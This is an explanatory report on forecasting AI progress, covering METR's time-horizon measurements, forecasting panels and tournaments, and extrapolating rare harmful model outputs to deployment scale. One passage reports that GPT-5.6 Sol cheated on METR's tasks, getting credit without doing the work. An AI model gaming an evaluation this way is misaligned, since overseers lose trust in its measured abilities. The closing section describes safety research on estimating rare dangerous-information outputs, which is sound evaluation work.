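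Pimpale and colleagues assumed a ceiling of 100%. An example with invented dates shows how much the wrong ceiling can matter. With a ceiling of 100%, an S-shaped curve that passes through 33% and 62% at two past dates reaches 87% at the target date, which is 6 points above the actual outcome. With a ceiling of 83.6%, a curve through the same two points reaches only 79%, slightly below the outcome.

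Retroactively removing the faulty problems would again change how accurate the forecast appears. If Claude Opus 4.5 failed all 82, it solved about 97% of the rest, so a forecast of 87% for valid problems would have been 10 points too low.

The real ceiling is less definite than this, because a correct solution can still pass a faulty test if it happens to match what the test expects. OpenAI also found that frontier models had seen some of the problems in training, so a model might reproduce the expected answer from memory. Memorization raises scores and faulty tests lower them, but the final percentage doesn't show the size of either effect. Someone has to inspect the problems one by one to find out. A forecaster should say in advance whether a later correction will apply to the score.

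### How METR estimates a time horizon

A benchmark score stops being informative as it nears 100%. METR designed its time horizon to measure agents on a scale with no fixed maximum. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) defines it as the time people typically take to do tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate.

METR pays people with relevant expertise to do a set of software and research tasks and records how long they take. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* describes how each model then attempts each task about eight times. A computer fits an S-shaped curve to the results, which can be written as

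chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (*t*/*h*)ᵝ)

where *t* is the human time for the task, *h* is the model's 50% time horizon and *β* controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If *h* is 60 minutes and *β* is 1, the model has a 20% chance of completing a four-hour task and an 80% chance of completing a 15-minute one. A horizon of 60 minutes doesn't mean that the agent works for an hour. It may finish in five minutes or take all day.

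Kwa and colleagues found that the time horizon of frontier models had doubled every 207 days, or about seven months, since 2019, and that growth might have sped up since 2024. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (July 2025) put the possible faster rate at one doubling every four months. Anyone extending the trend in 2025 therefore had two rates to choose from, and METR had not said which it expected.

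### The March 2025 trend on later models

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, had a horizon of 60 minutes. Extending the 207-day trend from that point gives a forecast for each later release. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the measured values for Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, and the other two follow from *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026).

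| Model | Release | 207-day trend | Measured horizon | Measured ÷ forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 1.7 hours | about 3 hours | 1.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 2.5 hours | about 5 hours | 2.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 2.6 hours | about 6 hours | 2.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 3.2 hours | about 12 hours | 3.8 |

Every forecast is too low, and the error grows. The four results aren't independent, because they share a starting point and most of their tasks, but the error would not grow steadily if the trend had the right slope.

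Because horizons grow by multiplication, it makes sense to measure the error in doublings. For Claude Opus 4.6, 346 days after Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the candidate rules compare as follows:

| Rule | When METR published the rate | Forecast | Error in doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | – | 1 hour | −3.6 |
| Doubling every 207 days | March 2025 | 3.2 hours | −1.9 |
| Doubling every four months | 2025, as a possibility | 7 hours | −0.7 |
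| Doubling every 89 days | January 2026 | 15 hours | +0.3 |

The 207-day trend has a skill score of 0.47 against "no change", and the four-month rate scores 0.79. The 89-day rate comes closest, but this comparison is very nearly a backtest for it, because METR (2026) fitted it in January 2026, when most of the year's models were already out.

The measured value is very uncertain. Cotra, who now works at METR, gives a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Even the low end is well above 3.2 hours, so the result counts against the 207-day trend. It doesn't distinguish between the two faster rates, because 7 hours and 15 hours are both inside the interval.

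The start and end figures are not strictly comparable either, because METR corrected its calculation in March 2026 and the 60-minute starting figure comes from a table published before then. The correction lowered the estimated horizons of recent models by up to 20%. If the starting figure should also be 20% lower, the forecast for Claude Opus 4.6 falls to about 2.6 hours and the error grows by a third of a doubling.

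METR had also changed the tasks. Time horizons since 2024 had doubled every 109 days on the old set and every 89 days on the new one. Extended over the same 346 days, those rates give time horizons of 9 hours and 15 hours. Forecasters therefore have to state which version of the test they are using, much as they have to state which text a loss forecast applies to.

### The November 2026 update

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) gave the 89-day rate a fairer test in METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, published on 20 November 2026. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites the news outlet The Information for the main result: recent models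 such as GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a work week, and the horizon doubles every 3.6 months.

In mid-January 2026 the longest measured horizon was Claude Opus 4.5's, at about 5 hours. Extrapolating from there to GPT-6 Astra's release in September gives about 45 hours with the 89-day doubling time and about 13 with the 207-day one. A work week is roughly 40 hours, so on this evidence the faster rate, which METR published before the model existed, predicted its horizon very well. However, the evidence is second-hand, "about a work week" is imprecise, and the tasks had changed again.

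The choice of growth rate matters more in longer-range forecasts. Kwa and colleagues extrapolated that within five years AI systems would be able to do many software tasks that take people a month. A month is about 167 working hours, or 7.4 doublings from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's one-hour time horizon. Models would reach a one-month horizon in May 2029 if the horizon doubles every 207 days, or in December 2026 if it doubles every 89 days.

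No formula for extending a trend can predict when the trend will break. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* summarises a separate METR report on Anthropic's models. METR found that their scores on a combined index of benchmarks have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). After twelve months at the new rate, a forecaster who had extended the earlier trend would be almost a year behind. Forecasters can limit such errors by deciding beforehand how many misses in the same direction should lead them to refit the trend.

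Uncertainty intervals for these trends are also often too narrow. For example, *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) fits lines to METR's horizons and estimates the uncertainty by resampling the models 10,000 times. According to the paper, the resulting bands reflect which models are in the sample but leave out the uncertainty in METR's tasks.

### When models outgrow the tasks

To estimate a model's time horizon, METR needs some tasks that the model completes and some that it fails. Lee explains that Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, so METR could set a rough lower bound on the model's capability but had little evidence for an upper bound. David Rein of METR wrote, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it."

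Long tasks are scarce because they are expensive. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) says most tasks in the original calculation took people 8 hours or less. The January 2026 set had 31 long tasks, but people had timed only five of them. The rest had estimated times, so errors in a few estimates could shift the horizon of every leading model.

Analysts who fit the trend usually follow METR's rule and leave out models with horizons above 16 hours, as *The Customer Is the Builder* does. This is sensible for fitting a line, since those values are unreliable, but it would be a bad rule for scoring a forecast because it removes the models most likely to show that the forecast was too low. A scorer could instead record the result as "more than 16 hours", which is enough to refute a forecast of 5 hours.

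In June 2026, METR's estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended on how it counted attempts in which the model cheated, getting credit without doing the work as intended. The estimate was 11 hours if those attempts counted as failures and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes. A third way of counting them gave 71 hours.

The highest of the three measured values is about 25 times the lowest, a difference of 4.6 doublings, or more than a year of progress at the 89-day rate. Starting from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's one hour, the 89-day rate gives about 40 hours for June 2026. That is nearly four times the lowest value, a little over half the middle one, and less than a sixth of the highest. The 207-day trend gives about 5 hours, which is below all three. Counting cheating as failure seems the most natural choice for a forecast of useful work, but the forecaster has to make that choice before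 seeing the three values.

### How reliable the scale is

Some errors in the human times have little effect on a forecast of growth. If every recorded time is half what it should be, every horizon is halved too, and the doubling time stays the same. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tested this by reanalysing METR's data. METR averages the times of people who succeeded at a task and ignores those who failed. Including the failures raised models' horizons by 28 to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people could shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

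An error that changes with the length of the task would not cancel out. ErnestScribbler points out that METR may have given harder tasks to stronger people, which would make long tasks look shorter than they are for a typical expert. Testing this requires data METR has not published. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin objects more broadly that the human sample is very small and drawn from METR's own peers.

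Equal steps on the scale may also differ in difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) reanalyses METR's 228 tasks and finds that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is much easier for models than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A model family that improved steadily would therefore seem to improve faster in the first range than in the second. This could explain part of the quick rise from 4 minutes for GPT-4 to 40 minutes for o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. The growth in 2025 is harder to dismiss, because the leading models were already in the more difficult range by then.

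### Benchmark tasks and real work

A forecast of the time horizon covers performance on METR's tasks, which are mostly self-contained and have answers a program can check, but people often read it as a forecast of what agents will do at work. In the November update, METR also asked models to design new evaluations, and according to Newsroom America, METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful.

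OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports agents' estimated success rates on the company's own research tasks. From March to October 2026, the rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Drawing an S-shaped curve like METR's through the middle of each range gives a 50% horizon of a little under an hour in March and a little over two hours in October. This rough calculation from two points implies that the horizon doubled about every five months. The October horizon is nearly twenty times shorter than the work week that METR's tasks suggest.

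In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam concludes from such data that forecasts based on METR's chart greatly overestimate what agents can do on real research. He also finds that the horizon for 80% success on OpenAI's internal tasks grew much more slowly between June and October than those forecasts predict. His criticism is strongest against using the chart to predict the automation of research. The 89-day rate can be a good forecast of METR's next measurement but a poor one of how much work an agent will finish at OpenAI, where the success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

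## Benchmark results predicted by panels of forecasters

Human forecasters can take into account news that a trend line leaves out, such as a new training technique or a rumour about a competitor's next model, and several organisations have asked panels of forecasters to predict benchmark scores. Some panels consist of AI experts. Others consist of superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, mostly about geopolitics. The psychologist Philip Tetlock and his collaborators first gave that name to the most accurate 2% of entrants in a tournament run by IARPA, a US intelligence research agency, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*.

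### Writing the question

A forecasting question has to state what will be measured, by what date and under which rules. Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, began an early forecasting contest on AI benchmarks in 2021. One of the benchmarks was MATH, a set of competition problems that his group had published. *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) defines the outcome as the highest credibly claimed accuracy of any machine-learning system as of 30 June, under conditions such as no training on the test questions.

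A forecasting question's conditions can change the outcome a lot. The result that counted for MATH in 2023 was 69.6%. Another method in the paper that reported this result scored about 10 points higher, but its training used data that the rules did not allow. Soon after the deadline, GPT-4 reached 84.3% with a tool that runs code. The question's designers had meant to exclude calculators, but a reader pointed out that the text on Metaculus, a public forecasting website, did not exclude them.

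An ambiguous question can also make the answers hard to interpret. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) described several scenarios for AI progress to its expert panel and asked what percentage of panelists would choose each one in December 2030. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's…* (2025) objects that the answers aren't probabilities. A panelist might think slow progress only slightly more likely than not, but expect everyone to recognise it if it came. That person could reasonably answer "100%" for the slow scenario. According to comments under FRI's *Introducing LEAP*, the institute revised its report after this criticism.

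### Combining the answers

The usual way to combine a panel's forecasts is to take the median, which a few extreme answers can't move far. If five people give an event probabilities of 5%, 10%, 20%, 40% and 75%, the median is 20% and the average is 30%.

| | Brier penalty if it happens | Brier penalty if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Typical forecaster (average of the five penalties) | 0.555 | 0.155 |
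| Median forecast | 0.640 | 0.040 |
| Average forecast | 0.490 | 0.090 |

The average forecast beats the typical forecaster by 0.065 whether or not the event happens. With the Brier score, this gap always equals the variance of the forecasters' probabilities, so averaging helps more when they disagree more. The median has no such guarantee, and here it does worse than the typical forecaster if the event happens.

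Each forecaster gives a probability distribution for a quantity such as a benchmark score. Metaculus averages these distributions, giving recent ones more weight. The average is wider than a typical forecaster's distribution because it also includes disagreement between forecasters. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that disagreement between experts and each expert's own uncertainty contributed about equally to the variation in the panel's forecasts. An averaged distribution would then have about twice the variance of a typical expert's. A published median shows neither the disagreement nor the individual uncertainty.

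Organisers can score a panel with a proper scoring rule, measure the distance between its median forecast and the outcome, or count how many forecasters' intervals contained the outcome.

### Steinhardt's contest

Steinhardt commissioned his forecasts through Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accuracy. In August and September 2021, its forecasters predicted the best score on four benchmarks at the end of June in each of the next four years. Each benchmark had a prize pool of $5,000. Steinhardt (2022), in *AI forecasting one year in*, reports the first results:

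| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | about 68% |
| Something Something v2 (recognising actions in video) | 73.0% | somewhat higher |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 (images altered to fool the model) | 70.4% | somewhat lower |

The MATH and MMLU results were both in the far tails of the panel's distributions. The best MATH score at the time of the forecast was 6.9%, and the panel's absolute error on MATH was only 13% smaller than if it had predicted no change (a skill score of 0.13).

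Google's Minerva model raised the record on MATH from about 7% to 50.3%, and Google published the result on the day the question closed. The forecast of 12.7% was therefore far too low, but it would have been too high if Google had published a day later.

The panel's distribution should still have allowed for such a jump. Few people had tried to solve MATH with a model by 2021, so the low scores were weak evidence of what a serious attempt could do. A reader of Steinhardt's post cited LAMBADA, a language benchmark where scores had risen from 7.3% to 49% within a year of its introduction. Forecasters outside Hypermind had the same problem. Steinhardt paid Samotsvety, a group with a good track record, about $2,500 for a separate forecast, and 50.3% was around the 75th percentile of its distribution for 2026. The forecaster Eli Lifland complained that Hypermind limited how wide a distribution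 could be, but thought the MATH result would very likely have been above his 95th percentile even without the limit.

In the next round, which closed in August 2022, the MATH result fell within the Hypermind panel's range, but GPT-4's MMLU score was again far outside it. Steinhardt had published his own forecasts a month earlier. The outcomes fell at the 41st percentile of his distribution for MATH and the 66th for MMLU, and he judged that the Metaculus crowd had done slightly better than he had. One contestant did not answer the MMLU question because they knew GPT-4's result many months before the public did.

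Steinhardt had also published his reasons, so he could check them as well as the numbers. He had correctly expected most of the MATH gain to come from several small improvements, including larger models. But he had forgotten that larger models would also train on more data, and that the next record-holder might have less specialised maths training than Minerva.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

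FRI's tournament of 2022 brought together 169 domain experts and superforecasters, who answered questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics and tried to persuade one another. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* scores the 38 questions, out of 172, whose outcomes are known. For four AI questions, it gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what happened:

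| Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU score | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY score (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

If each figure is the chance of a result at least as high, or as early, as the real one, a calibrated forecaster's figures would average about 50% over many questions. Both groups' figures were well below that. The superforecasters had been further off on MATH in the opening stage. Steinhardt notes that their 95th percentile for 2024 was then 55%, and that Minerva reached 50% at about the time those forecasts were due.

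General pessimism about technology doesn't explain these errors, because both groups were too optimistic about green technology. The superforecasters' median forecast for carbon dioxide captured directly from the air in 2024 was 0.32 million tonnes and the experts' was 0.60 million, but the actual amount was 0.01 million.

For its 2024 paper on dangerous-capability evaluations, Google DeepMind commissioned forecasters from the Swift Centre, a British forecasting organisation, to predict future results on its own tests. Forecasts about a developer's internal tests can be scored only if somebody runs the same tests on later models and publishes the results, whereas the record score on MATH is public.

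### The AI Digest survey for 2025

AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, surveyed 421 people on where several measures would stand at the end of 2025. Most came from its newsletter and posts on X. Half of them expected machines to be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, so they were unusually confident of fast progress. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives the median forecasts and the outcomes. The skill scores below compare the forecasts' absolute error with that of predicting no change.

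| Measure | Value at the time | Median forecast | Outcome | Skill score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 0.94 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 0.23 |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% | 0.57 |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 0.74 |
| FrontierMath (very hard maths) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 0.96 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7bn | $16bn | $30.4bn | 0.44 |
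| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's top problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% | −6.9 |

The panel beat "no change" on every benchmark, but some of the best results involved luck. On FrontierMath, the median of forecasts made before OpenAI announced its o3 model was about 30% too low and the median afterwards was about 10% too high, so the errors largely cancelled. OpenAI had also measured the starting score, whereas Epoch AI measured the final one, and o3 scored only 18.7% in Epoch AI's tests. The RE-Bench outcome comes from Gemini 3 Pro's results on five of the seven tasks, and untested newer models might have scored higher.

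Epoch AI read the few dozen explanations that respondents left. Many had expected developers to withhold high Cybench scores because a model that is good at cyberattacks attracts scrutiny. Some predicted a score near 90% on SWE-bench Verified, arguing that benchmark scores usually approach the maximum quickly once they start to climb. Epoch AI doubts that faulty problems limited the score, since the models it had tested had together solved 87% of the problems. OpenAI's later audit found more faults than Epoch AI had assumed.

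The largest surprise was revenue. The survey's starting figure was out of date, but even with the correct figure of $6.4bn, the more optimistic respondents might have predicted only a tripling, to $19.2bn. Revenue grew about 4.8-fold in the year.

Respondents also gave probabilities that OpenAI would raise the risk ratings it gives its models. The median forecasts were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for autonomy, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three ratings. The medians have an average Brier score of 0.258, slightly worse than the 0.25 from forecasting 50% for each.

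About a third of respondents also gave 80% intervals. These contained the outcome 87% of the time on SWE-bench Verified, 70% on Cybench and 58% on revenue. The average over the five benchmarks was 81%, close to the intended 80%. This is encouraging but limited evidence of calibration, because all the intervals for a benchmark are scored against the same outcome. The 684 intervals in the average therefore provide at most five tests.

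### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

FRI now runs LEAP, a standing panel of more than 330 experts and 60 superforecasters, and also surveys members of the public. It sends them new questions every month. Most of the questions are about future years, but two benchmark forecasts for the end of 2026 can already be partly checked.

In late 2025, LEAP asked forecasters to predict the best score in 2026 on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems. The median expert predicted 14% for 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that GPT-5.2 reached 33% on one set of problems after the survey closed. The best score for 2026 therefore can't be below 33%, so the median forecast was at least 19 points too low.

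That set had only 15 problems, as a reader of the post pointed out. GPT-5.2 solved five. The four best models when the question was asked had each solved one, covering three different problems. A model with a 20% chance on each problem would solve five or more about 16% of the time. If four such models tried independently, there is about a 50% chance that at least one would solve five or more. The question counts the highest score any model gets on any set, so good luck tends to raise the result, and a careful forecaster would have predicted more than the model's expected score. The median expert's forecast of 14% corresponds to about two problems.

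The other forecast concerns METR's time horizon. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that panelists in the survey of 20 April to 11 May 2026 predicted the longest horizon any model would reach at 80% success by the end of the year. The median prediction was 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and on 8 May METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3 hours 6 minutes.

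A rise from 1.5 to 3.4 hours between 20 April and the end of December implies a doubling time of about 216 days. That is close to METR's old 207-day trend, which newer models had exceeded for months. The 89-day doubling time, public since January, would have given about 11 hours.

Later evidence suggests the final answer will be above all three medians. METR's November update estimated that GPT-6 Astra's horizon at 50% success was about a work week. In April, the best 50% horizon was about 12 hours, eight times the best 80% horizon. If the same ratio holds for GPT-6 Astra, its 80% horizon is about 5 hours, although METR has changed the tasks since the panel answered.

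### Do forecasters underestimate AI progress?

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) states that AI experts and superforecasters in Steinhardt's contest systematically underestimated progress on benchmarks such as MATH. The first Hypermind round, the persuasion tournament, the AI Digest survey and LEAP together provide 14 benchmark forecasts whose direction of error is known, excluding the unfinished time-horizon question. Twelve were too low, two of them only slightly. The exceptions were Adversarial CIFAR-10 in 2022 and SWE-bench Verified in 2025.

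If the 14 forecasts were independent and equally likely to be too high or too low, there would be a less than 1% chance that at least 12 were too low. But they aren't independent, since one new model can raise many scores at once. Epoch AI found that results on the five benchmarks in the 2025 survey were quite correlated. The accuracy of each year's forecasts therefore depends mostly on how good that year's leading models turned out to be.

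If each target year counts as one outcome, the 14 forecasts give only four outcomes, for 2022, 2024, 2025 and 2026. Forecasts were mostly too low in all four years, which would happen by chance one time in 16. Results were mixed in 2023, when Hypermind's forecast was too low on MMLU but Steinhardt's and Metaculus's were close on both benchmarks.

The same correction applies to the persuasion tournament. If the four questions were independent, a calibrated forecaster would average 9.7% or less, as the superforecasters did, about one time in 1,000, and 24.6% or less, as the experts did, about one time in 25. If the four outcomes always moved together, those chances would be about one in 10 and one in 4. The actual chances are somewhere in between, so the evidence against the superforecasters is fairly strong, but the experts' result could plausibly be bad luck.

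Other evidence points the opposite way:

- **AI 2027.** This scenario, published in 2025, describes AI systems taking over AI research within a few years. Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo, two of its authors, later graded its early predictions and put reality behind the scenario's pace. A scenario is a single detailed story, not a median. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026), from the same group, says that its expected dates have since become slightly earlier.
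- **An older survey.** Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* looks back at predictions by 352 AI researchers about 32 milestones, such as writing school essays and folding laundry. Its overall verdict is that the researchers got the pace "just right".
- **Public attitudes.** The AI Digest respondents expected concern about technology to more than quadruple in 2025, and it rose only modestly.

The claim therefore holds best for benchmarks on which leading developers are actively trying to raise their scores, where panels' median forecasts have tended to be too low. Even for these benchmarks, raising every forecast by a fixed amount would be risky. The AI Digest panel was close on two benchmarks and too high on a third, and a correction large enough to fix its Cybench forecast would have made all three of those forecasts less accurate.

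### Experts, superforecasters and trend lines

Experts have predicted AI benchmark results somewhat better than superforecasters. In the persuasion tournament, experts gave all four AI outcomes a higher probability than superforecasters did, although the two groups were about equally accurate across all 38 questions. Steinhardt's ranking in 2023 was similar, with Metaculus and himself first, followed by the tournament's AI experts, its superforecasters and Hypermind. The tournament's questions were about 2024, so he compared its forecasts with newer Metaculus forecasts because the outcomes were not yet known.

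The difference between experts and superforecasters may not have lasted. LEAP's two groups usually give similar answers, and the superforecasters now expect faster progress on the time horizon. Their median date for a model that completes eight-hour tasks with 80% success is 2028, compared with 2030 for experts.

In the persuasion tournament, individual forecasters of both kinds were less accurate over the 38 questions than either a rule that extended the current trend or one that assumed no change. Taking the median of the forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, which gave weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule but no evidence that it beat the trend rule. These results are limited evidence about benchmark forecasts, however, because many of the 38 questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not happen.

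A closer comparison is possible for 2025, because Pimpale and colleagues extended trends on three of the benchmarks in the AI Digest survey. They forecast results for January 2026, almost the same date as the survey's. Where they made two forecasts, the table uses the one for the best agent set-ups.

| Benchmark | Trend forecast | AI Digest median | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 87% | 88% | 80.9% |
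| Cybench | 66% | 62% | 82% |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 | 1.1 | 1.13 |

The trend was slightly more accurate than the panel on SWE-bench Verified and Cybench, but the panel was much closer on RE-Bench. Pimpale and colleagues had not allowed for reasoning models, which AI Digest respondents with high RE-Bench forecasts tended to cite among their reasons. On LEAP's time-horizon question, however, the forecasters seem to have missed the acceleration. Extrapolating from METR's most recent growth rate would have shown them that 3.4 hours was probably too low.

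## Rare harmful answers extrapolated from small tests to deployment scale

Panels and trend lines mostly predict a model's best results, but before release a developer also needs to know about its worst answers, which may be too rare to appear in any test. Suppose one query in a million produces a harmful answer. A test of 1,000 queries has about a 0.1% chance of including such a query, but a service that handles ten million queries a day will receive about ten of them. If a developer sees no failures in 1,000 independent queries, the true failure rate could still be as high as 0.3% (the upper 95% confidence limit), which would mean 30,000 failures a day on that service.

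In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues propose a way to extrapolate from a small test to a much larger number of queries. Most of them worked at Anthropic, which published the method in February 2025.

### A probability for each query

A chatbot usually picks each token at random, according to the probabilities it computes, so the same query can get thousands of refusals and then a harmful answer. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) measured this on 313 harmful requests. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose the most probable token, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of requests. When the researchers sampled 10,000 answers to each request, 74% of requests got at least one harmful answer. For Microsoft's Phi-4, the share rose from 1% to 27%.

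The elicitation probability of a query is the probability that it makes a model produce a specified behaviour. It distinguishes between queries that look equally safe when each is tried once. If one query has an elicitation probability of one in 1,000 and another has one in a billion, both will almost certainly get a safe answer on a single try, but the first is a million times more likely to get a harmful one. Jones and colleagues use the highest elicitation probabilities in a small test to predict the highest among many more queries.

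### Extending the tail

They convert each elicitation probability *p* to a score, using natural logarithms:

*ψ* = −log(−log *p*)

The double logarithm stretches the range from 0 to 1 over the whole number line, and a higher score means a greater risk. They then take the ten highest scores in the test and fit a straight line to the logarithm of *S*(*ψ*), the share of queries that score above *ψ*:

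log *S*(*ψ*) = *aψ* + *b*

The slope *a* is negative, because fewer queries reach higher scores. To forecast the worst of *n* queries, they set *S* to 1/*n* and solve for the score:

*ψ*(*n*) = −(log *n* + *b*) ÷ *a*

Converting back gives *p* = exp(−exp(−*ψ*)). On this line, −log *p* shrinks by the same factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. For example, with invented values, suppose −log *p* for the worst query is 10 at 1,000 queries and 7 at 10,000, so each tenfold increase multiplies it by 0.7:

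| Number of queries | −log *p* of the worst query | Elicitation probability *p* |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.00005 |
| 10,000 | 7 | 0.0009 |
| 100,000 | 4.9 | 0.007 |
| 1 million | 3.4 | 0.03 |
| 10 million | 2.4 | 0.09 |

The worst query in the small test produces the behaviour about once in 22,000 tries, while the worst of ten million queries produces it about once in 11 tries.

A single test of 10,000 queries can supply the top two rows, because its tenth-highest probability is an estimate of the level that one query in 1,000 exceeds. In a test of any size, the ten highest scores cover only about one factor of ten in the number of queries. The rest of the line is extrapolated, so small errors grow quickly. The forecast for ten million queries would be 4% if the value at 10,000 were 7.5 instead of 7, and 17% if it were 6.5.

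The worst query's elicitation probability also depends partly on chance. The forecast is the level that one query in *n* exceeds, and the worst of *n* queries will exceed it about 63% of the time. In the example, even if the line were exactly right, the worst of ten million queries would have an elicitation probability between 6% and 22% in nine cases out of ten.

### Why a straight line

The line comes from extreme value theory, a branch of statistics engineers use to estimate the size of rare floods from short records. Its central theorem concerns the largest of many independent draws from one distribution. If the rescaled maximum settles into a stable distribution as the number of draws grows, that distribution is one of three types: Gumbel, Fréchet or Weibull. The Fréchet type comes from heavy tails, in which extreme values are fairly common, and the Weibull type from tails with a fixed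 upper limit. Many familiar distributions, including the normal and the exponential, lead to the Gumbel type.

For a Gumbel distribution with location *μ* and width *β*, the share of values above *x* is

*S*(*x*) = 1 − exp(−e^(−(*x* − *μ*)/*β*))

When *x* is large, the inner exponential *ε* is very small, so 1 − e^(−*ε*) is close to *ε*. The logarithm of *S*(*x*) is then approximately −(*x* − *μ*)/*β*, which is a straight line in *x*.

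Jones and colleagues argue that elicitation scores belong to the Gumbel type, though the theorem doesn't establish this. They draw an analogy with the scaling laws for training loss, since taking the worst of more and more queries is also a kind of optimisation. The analogy is a reason to try fitting a line, but only experiments can show whether it works.

Even when a distribution belongs to the Gumbel type, the line may also not stay straight over a long distance. In a normal distribution, one value in 100 is more than 2.33 standard deviations above the mean, and one in 1,000 is more than 3.09 above. A straight line through those two points predicts 6.15 for one in ten million, but the true figure is 5.20. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, therefore set a stricter requirement that the line stay nearly straight all the way to the deployment's size. The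 test queries must also be independent draws from the same distribution as the deployment queries, and they must include the kinds of query that will produce the worst results.

### Forecasts of dangerous information

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for information about ten dangerous chemicals and nine biological topics. A version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without the usual refusals wrote 100,000 queries for each. The models tested were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their base models, which had not been through post-training.

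For most of the experiments, the elicitation probability was the probability of one fixed sentence containing the dangerous information, or of a key word in that sentence. A computer can calculate either of these in a single pass, without sampling any answers. The researchers forecast three quantities:

- Worst-query risk is the highest elicitation probability among *n* queries.
- Behaviour frequency is the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a threshold, such as 50%.
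- Aggregate risk is the chance of at least one harmful answer when the model answers each of *n* queries once.

Aggregate risk can be high even if no query is especially dangerous. If each of ten million queries has a one-in-ten-million chance of eliciting a harmful answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer is 63%.

As a baseline, Jones and colleagues fitted a normal distribution to all the test scores, which is equivalent to assuming that −log *p* is log-normal. This baseline extrapolates from typical queries, whereas their own method uses only the ten worst. The errors below are average absolute errors in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means the forecast was ten times too high or too low. The last two rows come from the experiments on misaligned actions described later.

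| Forecast | Tail line | Log-normal baseline | Skill score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk, dangerous information | 1.67 | 2.37 | 0.29 |
| Behaviour frequency, dangerous information | 0.80 | 3.66 | 0.78 |
| Aggregate risk, dangerous information | 1.29 | 2.52 | 0.49 |
| Worst-query risk, misaligned actions | 0.06 | 0.12 | 0.52 |
| Behaviour frequency, misaligned actions | 1.05 | 4.10 | 0.74 |

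The researchers extrapolated from tests of 100 to 1,000 queries. They predicted worst-query risk for sets of 10,000 to 90,000 queries and aggregate risk for sets of up to 500,000, which they made by drawing repeatedly from the same 100,000.

The worst-query forecasts missed by an average of 1.67 powers of ten, or a factor of 47, yet 72% of them were within a factor of ten. The other 28% must therefore have missed by more than three powers of ten on average. Many of these misses would make no practical difference, since some of the actual probabilities were as low as 10⁻⁴⁰ and the average error in the probability itself was below 0.02. Anthropic's summary for general readers, *Forecasting rare language model behaviors*, reports that 86% of forecasts were within a factor of ten, but that figure covers only forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000.

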